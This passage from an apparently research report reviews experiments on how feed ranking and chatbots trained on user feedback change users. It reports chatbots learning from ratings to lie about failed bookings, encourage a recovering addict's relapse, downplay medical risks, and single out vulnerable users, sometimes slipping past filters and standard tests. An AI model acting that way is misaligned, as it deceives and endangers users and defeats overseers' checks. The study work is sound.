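The algorithm's choices made readers 0.27 SD angrier and worsened their feelings about the opposing political side by 0.17 SD. For political posts alone, anger rose by 0.37 SD. Users also said they valued the algorithm's political posts 0.18 SD less than those in the chronological feed, which suggests that the algorithm was not simply showing people the angry political posts they wanted.

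Readers of the ranked feed felt more of all four emotions that Milli and colleagues measured, including happiness, which rose by 0.12 SD. The researchers had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention and a pleasant feed ought to bring people back. The finding matters for the view that A/B tests protect users, since Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed increased time on the platform.

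The experiment comes closer than the others to isolating what ranking by engagement selects, because its baseline accounts for whom people follow and its survey shows which posts they say they want. Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by those stated preferences. The new feed contained less anger and was less partisan, but it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A company that replaced clicks with survey answers could therefore get a calmer feed that also exposed people to fewer opposing views.

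These were reactions to single posts, and nobody knows whether they last. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) followed people for longer in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Before the 2024 US election, they recruited 1,256 users of X to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The feeds stayed normal for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved such posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

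People rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in US partisan hostility. But both results only just reached statistical significance, and the survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the changes may not have lasted.

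The effect on mood was larger but faded sooner. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower. Seeing more hostile posts raised both ratings by similar amounts. The survey afterwards showed no significant difference in emotions.

Piccardi and colleagues used their own rule to vary which posts people saw, and did not change X's training. Their experiment shows that the posts a feed selects can change how people feel about their political opponents, but not that training for engagement would select those posts. People engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones.

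### Habits and later clicks

A feed gains by changing its users only if the change brings in more reward later. Higher engagement during an experiment is not enough to show this, because people may simply prefer the feed they have been given. When Facebook and Instagram became less engaging in 2020, for example, users still wanted to scroll. They spent 36 percent more time on TikTok and 20 percent more on YouTube, according to Iyer.

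Gauthier and colleagues have better evidence of a lasting habit. Among people who had been using X's chronological feed, about 12 percent of those switched to the algorithmic feed were following a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed. To separate this from what the algorithm displayed, the researchers looked at what each person would have seen on a chronological feed. Those switched to the algorithm would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts, only because of whom they now followed.

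A long-horizon system could learn from such an effect, since a decision to follow someone appears in the log and influences every later visit. The experiment does not show that a system learned this, or that the new followers clicked more as a result. Follows are also convenient to measure because they last until the user undoes them, but a follow may reflect a new interest or just one press of a button.

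In the experiment with hostile posts, people's feelings changed but their engagement did not change significantly. If hostility does not affect engagement, it brings a feed no extra reward for training to reinforce. But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 percent of posts, against 0.52 percent in their control group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant. Kuaishou counts gains of half a percent in time spent as successes, and an experiment with 1,256 people could not detect gains that small.

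### Covert argument by a chatbot

Chatbots can change minds more effectively than feeds, but only if people talk to them about the subject. Most experiments on chatbot persuasion pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics.

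Researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 US registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was instructed to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

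Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert argument changed that share by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

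Lack of opportunity cannot fully explain the small effect. Among people who received a covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD. The third of participants with the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be weak persuasion. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

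The open conversation also had the advantage that people answered the questions immediately afterwards. People who had an opening for the covert argument in the last day before the survey moved by 0.099 SD, compared with 0.059 SD for those with an opening in the last week. These groups were not randomly assigned, but the pattern suggests the effect fades. It does not always fade quickly. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

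All this persuasion came from written instructions, not from training on users' reactions. Such training might have discouraged it. People who used the covert chatbot sent about as many messages as the other participants, but they rated it as more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that a company would lose users if its chatbot tried harder to persuade them.

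Training a chatbot on users' reactions gives it no particular incentive to change their views on basic income. It could get more reward by changing how users feel about the chatbot itself, and it has an opportunity to do so in every conversation. The small effect of covert political argument is therefore reassuring about the danger of a company quietly steering elections, but much less reassuring about the danger of users growing attached to the chatbot.

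### Companionship and reliance

The evidence on attachment mostly concerns how chatbots behave, not how companies trained them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. It reports that people who talked to a relationship-seeking version expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5).

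The effect was greatest for moderately relationship-seeking versions. If actual use follows the same pattern, a company that adjusted its chatbot to bring users back might settle on a friendly manner that would alarm nobody. But people may not do what they intend. How often they said goodbye to the chatbot, a behavioural sign of attachment, did not differ significantly on average between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

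People who felt more distress at separation from the AI also intended to seek more AI companionship, and the link was stronger with relationship-seeking versions. This is consistent with attachment making people want more AI companionship, which would reward a long-horizon system for encouraging attachment. But the link is only a correlation, and people who were already lonely might score high on both.

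Sycophancy is more relevant to this report because training on approval is known to encourage it. Anderson and colleagues cite 2026 research by Cheng and others in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for others' benefit. They also cite 2025 work by Luettgau and others in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots but their well-being did not improve. Both findings suggest that a user's approval is a poor guide to the user's interests. Anderson and colleagues do not give the size of these effects, so they do not show how much reliance a given amount of sycophancy produces.

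Personalisation may also affect users' behaviour. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had answers from a survey about the user, and some had neither. The personalised versions changed how people sought advice and shared information. The study tested the effect of the information the chatbot had about people, not the effect of what it optimised, and five days is too short to establish a habit.

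Researchers from OpenAI and MIT measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use in a longer randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They argue that heavy use cannot by itself explain how chatbots affect people, because the user's behaviour and the chatbot's behaviour influence each other. Earlier studies had found that chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term, but also that some users of Replika, a companion app, came to feel responsible for the chatbot's supposed needs. Companies already count messages per day, but that count would not distinguish these two effects.

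### How large the changes are

Randomised experiments have changed people's opinions, hostility, mood and some online habits. Most of the evidence on reliance is about what people say they intend to do. The table gives the clearest estimates.

| User state | What researchers varied | Change | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | X's ranking algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) | 0.12 SD across all policy and news questions | After 7 weeks |
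| Opinion | Covert argument by a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 0.034 SD | After 8 weeks |
| Opinion | One open argument by a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 SD | Immediately |
| Hostility to the other party | Hostile posts in a feed (Piccardi and colleagues) | 2 to 2.5 points out of 100 | The day after a 7-day change |
| Anger | Hostile posts in a feed (Piccardi and colleagues) | About 5 points out of 100 | While scrolling |
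| Habit | X's ranking algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3.7 percentage points more people following a conservative account | After 7 weeks |
| Reliance | A relationship-seeking chatbot (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) | 5.8 percentage points in intention to seek AI companionship | After talking to it |

Most of these effects are far smaller than those in the simulations, where a feed could nearly double a user's chance of clicking on some items within 30 recommendations. They also can't be assumed to add up week after week. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income every week and saw no sign that the covert chatbot's influence was growing. But if people are led to choose different sources, the effect can continue after the original influence ends, as the accounts people followed on X suggest.

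Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds also miss effects that reach everyone. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts will then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues point out that the long-term effect on what people read could therefore be larger than comparing the two feeds would show.

A small average effect may understate what RL could do, because the experiments mostly gave everyone in a group the same treatment, whether or not it suited them. A system trained on reactions can learn which people respond to which items and concentrate on those cases, if the response brings reward. An average near zero is also consistent with a few people changing a great deal, and experiments with a few thousand participants are poorly suited to finding them.

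## Whether chatbots trained on user feedback learn to manipulate

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots how to influence people. A company that trains on users' reactions gives no such instruction, but the training reinforces whatever earns good ratings, which may include deception or flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots trained on simulated ratings learned to lie, flatter and encourage dangerous behaviour. Evidence from real users is less dramatic, but suggests that people often give good ratings to replies that encourage false beliefs.

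### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each conversation began from one of about 128,000 openings. The chatbot replied, and another language model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. That model assigned a probability to every rating, so the score was a weighted average:

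score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The program treated the best-scored sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-scored sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. A training method called KTO then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. KTO does not need two answers to the same question, so it suits real ratings, where a user normally sees only one. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

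A company that kept retraining its chatbot on ratings from current users would follow much the same loop. Williams and colleagues also tried training the chatbot to imitate only the best conversations, which is close to rejection sampling. The results were similar, but the chatbot learned more slowly and less reliably.

### What the chatbots learned

A separate chatbot was trained in each of four settings. The table shows the average rating before and after training in the runs where every simulated user was willing to reward bad behaviour.

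| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encourage harmful habits | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | Hide the fact that a booking had failed | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on actions | Play down the risks of a harmful choice | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | Agree with the user, however extreme the view | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In the therapy-talk setting, users wanted to give in to a harmful habit and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them. When a chef recovering from heroin addiction wanted to use the drug again before a food critic's visit, the trained chatbot told him it was a great idea. In the political setting, the chatbot worked out users' opinions from how they phrased their questions. It was already fairly sycophantic before training, and training made it agree even with a user who suggested that leaders sometimes need violence.

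In the booking setting, the tool failed every time and the user could not see the error message. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to announce that the booking had succeeded. Users would give this false confirmation a thumbs-up long before they could arrive at the restaurant and find they had no table. Sometimes the chatbot instead questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

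The advice setting comes closest to user tampering. Its users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping a day of the medicine that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. In the simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot could therefore gain by changing what the user did:

reply → user's decision → later rating

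The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues still call this feedback gaming, because they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's values.

None of this required a long horizon. Conversations lasted one reply in therapy talk and politics, and two in the other settings. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was unstable and did not make the chatbots much more harmful. They attribute this to a weakness in their method, so the result is weak evidence of what better long-horizon training would do.

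Some of the bad behaviour spread to settings the chatbot had not been trained in. The chatbot trained only to give advice also lied about bookings, and its average rating in that setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

Williams and colleagues also let trained chatbots reason in a private scratchpad before replying. Some of this reasoning was consistent with a deliberate strategy to manipulate the user. More often, the chatbots justified their harmful advice as good for the user. A company that searched a chatbot's reasoning for explicit plans to manipulate people could therefore miss much of the behaviour.

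### Singling out vulnerable users

Real users would not all reward bad behaviour, so Williams and colleagues trained therapy chatbots on a mixture of users. Most rewarded honest help, while a minority rewarded only encouragement. Before each conversation, the chatbot received a profile of the user, similar to the memory feature in commercial chatbots. The profiles described users in the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

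Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the others well. In one comparison, the chatbot received the same message with two different user profiles. The message was from a restaurant owner called Mateo, who wrote that he had yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the profile described him as open to feedback, the chatbot praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When the profile said he thought the chatbot's advice was infallible, the chatbot told him to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

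The average ratings show why a company might not notice.

| Therapy chatbot | Rating from vulnerable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with only vulnerable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2 percent vulnerable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Ordinary users would have hated the chatbot trained only with vulnerable people, but both groups preferred the one trained on the mixture to the original. If 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the average rating would rise from 6.7 to 7.1, and nearly nine-tenths of that gain would come from ordinary users. An A/B test comparing average ratings would therefore favor the chatbot trained on the mixture.

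Training can produce this pattern without any instruction to look for vulnerable people. Vulnerable users rate a chatbot highly for encouraging a harmful habit and other users rate it poorly, so the chatbot gets the highest ratings by using whatever information distinguishes the two groups. Training on annotators' ratings gives a chatbot less opportunity to do this, because it usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

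Williams and colleagues tested whether the word "gullible" in the profile prompted the behaviour. Half the users in the test were vulnerable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot still learned to treat the groups differently, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that telling a model that someone is gullible may make it more careful at first.

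Other versions had no profile, and the opening messages gave little or no clue about which users were vulnerable. A chatbot that could see a user's second message still learned to tell vulnerable users from others, but less accurately. It behaved harmfully in about 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with others. Withholding profiles would therefore make targeting less precise without preventing it, and the chatbot would also behave harmfully towards some ordinary users.

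### Safety data and standard tests

Williams and colleagues continued safety training by adding examples of good and bad answers from two public safety datasets to each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up 75 percent of the data. This is probably because the examples came from other kinds of conversation, so the chatbot could learn to behave well in those and still learn harmful behaviour from vulnerable users' ratings.

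The safety data did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests. The table shows three of these tests, and higher numbers mean worse behaviour. The first measures how much a user's suggestion changes the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much the chatbot's feedback on a piece of work changes when users say, for example, that they like the work. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

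| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2 percent vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

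The tests partly detected the change in the political chatbot and in the therapy chatbot trained only with vulnerable users, but missed it in the others. The booking chatbot had learned to lie but scored the same as the original model. The advice chatbot scored better than the original, and the therapy chatbot with added safety data did so on all three tests.

This is not very surprising, because a quiz does not include a failed booking or a user whose profile marks them as vulnerable. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. Only the company that trained the model can easily do this, so an outside tester with a standard set of questions would be at a disadvantage.

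### Filtering with another model

A company could also remove harmful conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to do this. They tried several sets of instructions, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best across the four settings.

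In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted tickets to *Swan Lake* but worried that it might be slow. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that the ballet's pace "might not be for everyone" and offered to look for something livelier, without mentioning the failure. The filter struggled to detect such replies, even though its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

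The filter worked better in therapy and political conversations, where it removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbots still became harmful. They had trained only on borderline conversations that passed the filter, and learned to go further than those examples. A filter could therefore catch most obvious cases without preventing the behaviour.

More recent work suggests that general-purpose models are still poor at recognising such replies. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a commercial goal hidden from customers, such as persuading an airline passenger to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or money troubles to argue for the company's preferred option. Language models with no special training for the task averaged at most 62 percent accuracy in identifying these replies,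 where guessing would give 50 percent. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79 percent, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from those examples. This is a problem for filtering, because a chatbot in training can discover tactics that nobody has labelled.

Han and colleagues at Meta had a related problem when they trained a model to predict which replies users would give a heart. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the model sometimes penalised a chatbot for properly refusing a request. Filtering out such data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward. Safety violations still rose slightly in the chatbots trained to earn hearts.

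### Larger models and real people

The main weakness of the experiment is that Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerabilities into their simulated users, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote polarisation into their simulated readers. In therapy talk, vulnerable users gave good ratings only when the chatbot endorsed the harmful choice. A real person with an addiction might welcome encouragement one day and resent it the next. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that it was unrealistic for the booking tool to fail consistently and for harmful actions to keep leading to good ratings. Their results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it.

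They reply that only a small minority of users need to give such feedback, and the experiment with 2 percent of users supports them. The booking result depends even less on unusual users, because nobody can give a low rating to a lie they haven't discovered. That result is probably the most likely to carry over to real products, at least where mistakes take time to discover.

Some experiments with real people support this. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sabour and others that gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and others in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince people that wrong answers were right. However, the people whose chatbot covertly argued against their views on basic income found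 it more biased and were less inclined to keep using it. Users may be quicker to penalise a chatbot for influence that contradicts their views than for influence that pleases them.

The small size of the model is a weaker objection. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. Harmful behaviour increased substantially in these too. They think it could have increased more, because they spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma.

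Newer models varied widely in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in no more than 2.1 percent of replies, while three Gemini models did so in 86 to 91 percent when openly instructed to pursue it. But resisting an instruction does not guarantee that a model would resist training, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct also behaved well in most of the settings before it was trained on ratings.

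Other recent studies test parts of the problem. *CogManip* (2026) examined manipulation in 1,000 longer conversations, but it too used simulated users, and it warns that they may not resist as real people do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used human participants in the United States, Britain and India, and measured how models behaved and what people then believed and did, but it did not train the models on the participants' reactions. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained models on simulated users but did not test them on people. It cautions that higher rewards do not show that users benefit, especially when the task is to persuade them.

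In the closest test with real users, Han and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to earn hearts from users. Their chatbots learned to be cheerful and to say goodbye too often, which is feedback gaming but hardly manipulation. In one example, the higher-scoring reply to an unhappy user added reassurance and a list of support services. This is some evidence that approval from real users can reward kindness as well as bad advice.

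However, Han and colleagues did not measure manipulation or look separately at vulnerable people. They also trained against a fixed model of past reactions, whereas Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every round, which lets a chatbot build on a trick that has just worked.

Jackson and colleagues collect new reactions as they train Cursor's coding model. Their model learned tricks, such as issuing broken commands, that exploited how the company converted reactions into a reward. The engineers could correct these tricks by changing that calculation. If a chatbot earned genuine praise by encouraging someone's addiction, the calculation would contain no error to correct.

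Williams and colleagues also point to real cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm. They write that the best-known cases happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but people in distress may also be more likely to use such services, and nobody has shown that the training caused the behaviour.

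### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure in a major chatbot is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI says its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the update's changes together weakened that signal's influence, and that the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse because such ratings can favour agreement. OpenAI also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes increased sycophancy, although it had no evidence that this happened generally.

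The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

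The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This weakens the view that A/B tests protect users. Meta's version 12 failed its test because people chatted less, but the sycophantic GPT-4o did well in its test because people liked it. Its training and its test both relied on users' approval, so the test could not reveal that approval had become a poor guide. Supporters of measurement can reply that monitoring after release exposed the problem within two days, but the behaviour was obvious to many users. Monitoring would be much less likely to catch a chatbot that gave bad advice only to a few vulnerable users.

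OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said problems such as deception or a harmful personality could now block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try certain updates early.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' reactions. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction could help if people later recognise that flattery served them badly. But, like training on delayed surveys, it could also reward the system for changing what satisfies people. Much would depend on how OpenAI measured satisfaction, which the statement does not explain.

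The episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because several things changed at once and OpenAI's accounts do not compare the update with a version that lacked only the new signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on training from human preferences, where most of the evidence is observational and it is often unclear whether the increase in sycophancy comes from the reward, the training algorithm or both. OpenAI also did not report that the model had learned to single out vulnerable users the way the simulated therapy chatbot did.

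### How people rated risky conversations

Real ratings can show whether users would reward such behaviour, even if no chatbot is trained on them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The paper calls these risks forms of "disempowerment potential". In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

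Another version of Claude classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a validation test, over 95 percent of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in only 0.076 percent of conversations, but that would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. This is consistent with training on users' reactions having worked better in coding tools.

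Vulnerable users were also common enough to make the simulated 2 percent look plausible. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe signs of vulnerability in about 31,000 conversations, roughly 2 percent of the total. But they defined vulnerability by circumstances such as a crisis or isolation, and many people in those circumstances would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves.

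Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that went against their own values. These users often expressed regret, for instance after sending a message that did not sound like them.

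Ratings may therefore discourage harm only when the user recognises it, as with the false booking confirmations. A user who believes a chatbot when it confirms a conspiracy has no reason to complain. Users may also regret a conversation too late to affect its rating, because many will not return to report what happened.

The comparison does not show that people preferred the risky replies to better ones. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who come for reassurance may tend to give higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across topics, so differences in topic probably do not explain the result. But people who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't.

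Users in these conversations typically asked for validation, moral verdicts or instructions, and Claude supplied them, so it would also be misleading to call most of the conversations manipulation. When users' beliefs were at risk, the conversation often escalated as the user built on each confirmation. This looks more like the sycophancy in simulated therapy talk than the deception in the booking setting, where users did not get the truthful answer they wanted.

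Risky conversations became more common in the rated data during 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether changes in the models were responsible. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

They also tested whether a reward model would favour risky answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. If the model favoured risky replies, their share of the picks would have grown with the size of the group, but the share barely changed in either direction.

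Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It did not amplify the behaviour that users seem to rate highly, which is partly reassuring, but it did not reliably discourage that behaviour either. Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the test with a reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up ratings, which would have shown more directly what a chatbot learns from those ratings.

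## What a restriction would have to cover: the algorithm, the signal or the behaviour

A chatbot can learn harmful habits from its users' approval without RL. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot only to imitate its best-rated conversations, it learned much the same behaviour, though more slowly. Meta kept user signals out of its final RL reward but still chose between versions by how much people used them. A ban on RL would allow both practices, so anyone drafting a restriction has to decide whether it should cover the algorithm, the signal or the resulting behaviour.

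### Accidents of exploration

In the earlier example, two exploratory showings raise the provocative item's chance of a click from 0.4 to 0.6. This is higher than the calm item's 0.5, so a myopic feed then keeps showing the provocative item. A feed that tries the provocative item at random once in twenty steps will, on average, have shown it twice by step forty.

This assumes that the feed tracks how often the user has seen the item. A cruder feed that keeps a single average would take longer to choose the item over the calm one. After three showings the average is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5, equal to the calm item's, and after four it is 0.55. In both cases the user changes by accident, and the myopic feed then exploits the change.

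A company could get the same result from feeds that do not learn. Suppose engineers write one feed that always shows the calm item and another that always shows the provocative item, then release whichever gets more clicks in an A/B test. The length of the test acts as a horizon, although neither feed has one. The calm feed wins by 1.0 to 0.9 if each user takes two steps during the test, but the provocative feed wins by 7 to 5 if each takes ten.

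### Selection among myopic learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how selection affects systems that do learn. A system may be able to gain by changing its users but never learn to, because its training ignores later rewards. They called this a hidden incentive and tested whether changes to the training could reveal it.

Their simplest RL test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. Always cooperating therefore yields 0.5 more per step than always defecting, but a program that counts only its immediate reward should defect. Programs given ordinary myopic training almost always defected.

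Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many programs in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their learning settings. Each program still learned only from its immediate reward. But programs that tended to cooperate benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. In large populations, the programs often came to cooperate.

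Myopic training can fail even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. A program that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can therefore attribute a reward to its present move when its previous move produced it. An inspector who checked only the discount factor would miss this failure.

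Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed that learned to predict which type of article a user would click. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With the outer loop, the feed became accurate sooner, but users' interests shifted faster and further. Above 60 percent accuracy, feeds trained with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate feeds trained without it.

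The mix of users also changed, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. A feed can become more accurate by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, and a rule about preference shifts would not cover this. Krueger and colleagues built these reactions into the simulated users, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify them.

Companies that run A/B tests also have an outer loop. Meta, for example, used engagement tests to choose training methods as well as model versions. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta switched to a different RL algorithm after the new algorithm raised engagement breadth by 1.52 percent in an A/B test. In another test, RL on conversations with the latest model, rather than with older models, raised engagement depth by 10.6 percent.

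Meta's selection among chatbots is much weaker than the selection in the experiments. Population-based training repeatedly copies the winners' weights, whereas Meta starts each new chatbot from Llama 3.1 and tests only a few candidates on users. Each new version reuses the winning recipe and conversations with earlier versions, but not their weights.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice to improve its environment moves on before the benefit arrives, so a competitor gets it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some small populations. Context swapping did not work well in the simulated news feed.

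A company could try something similar by rotating users among the versions it is testing. If one version got someone hooked on Monday, the extra use on Tuesday would count toward another version. But rotation would make it harder to measure the lasting effects of any one version, and the result in the news feed gives little reason to expect rotation to protect users.

### Imitating what an audience prefers

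In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training on an audience's choices would make language models less honest. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message.

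This is ordinary supervised training on selected examples, with no numerical reward and no horizon beyond a single message. It is still very close to RL, because a basic RL update would push the model in the same direction if the preferred message were given a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0.

The table shows how often the trained models beat the original models with the simulated audience and how often another language model judged their messages to be deceptive.

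| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
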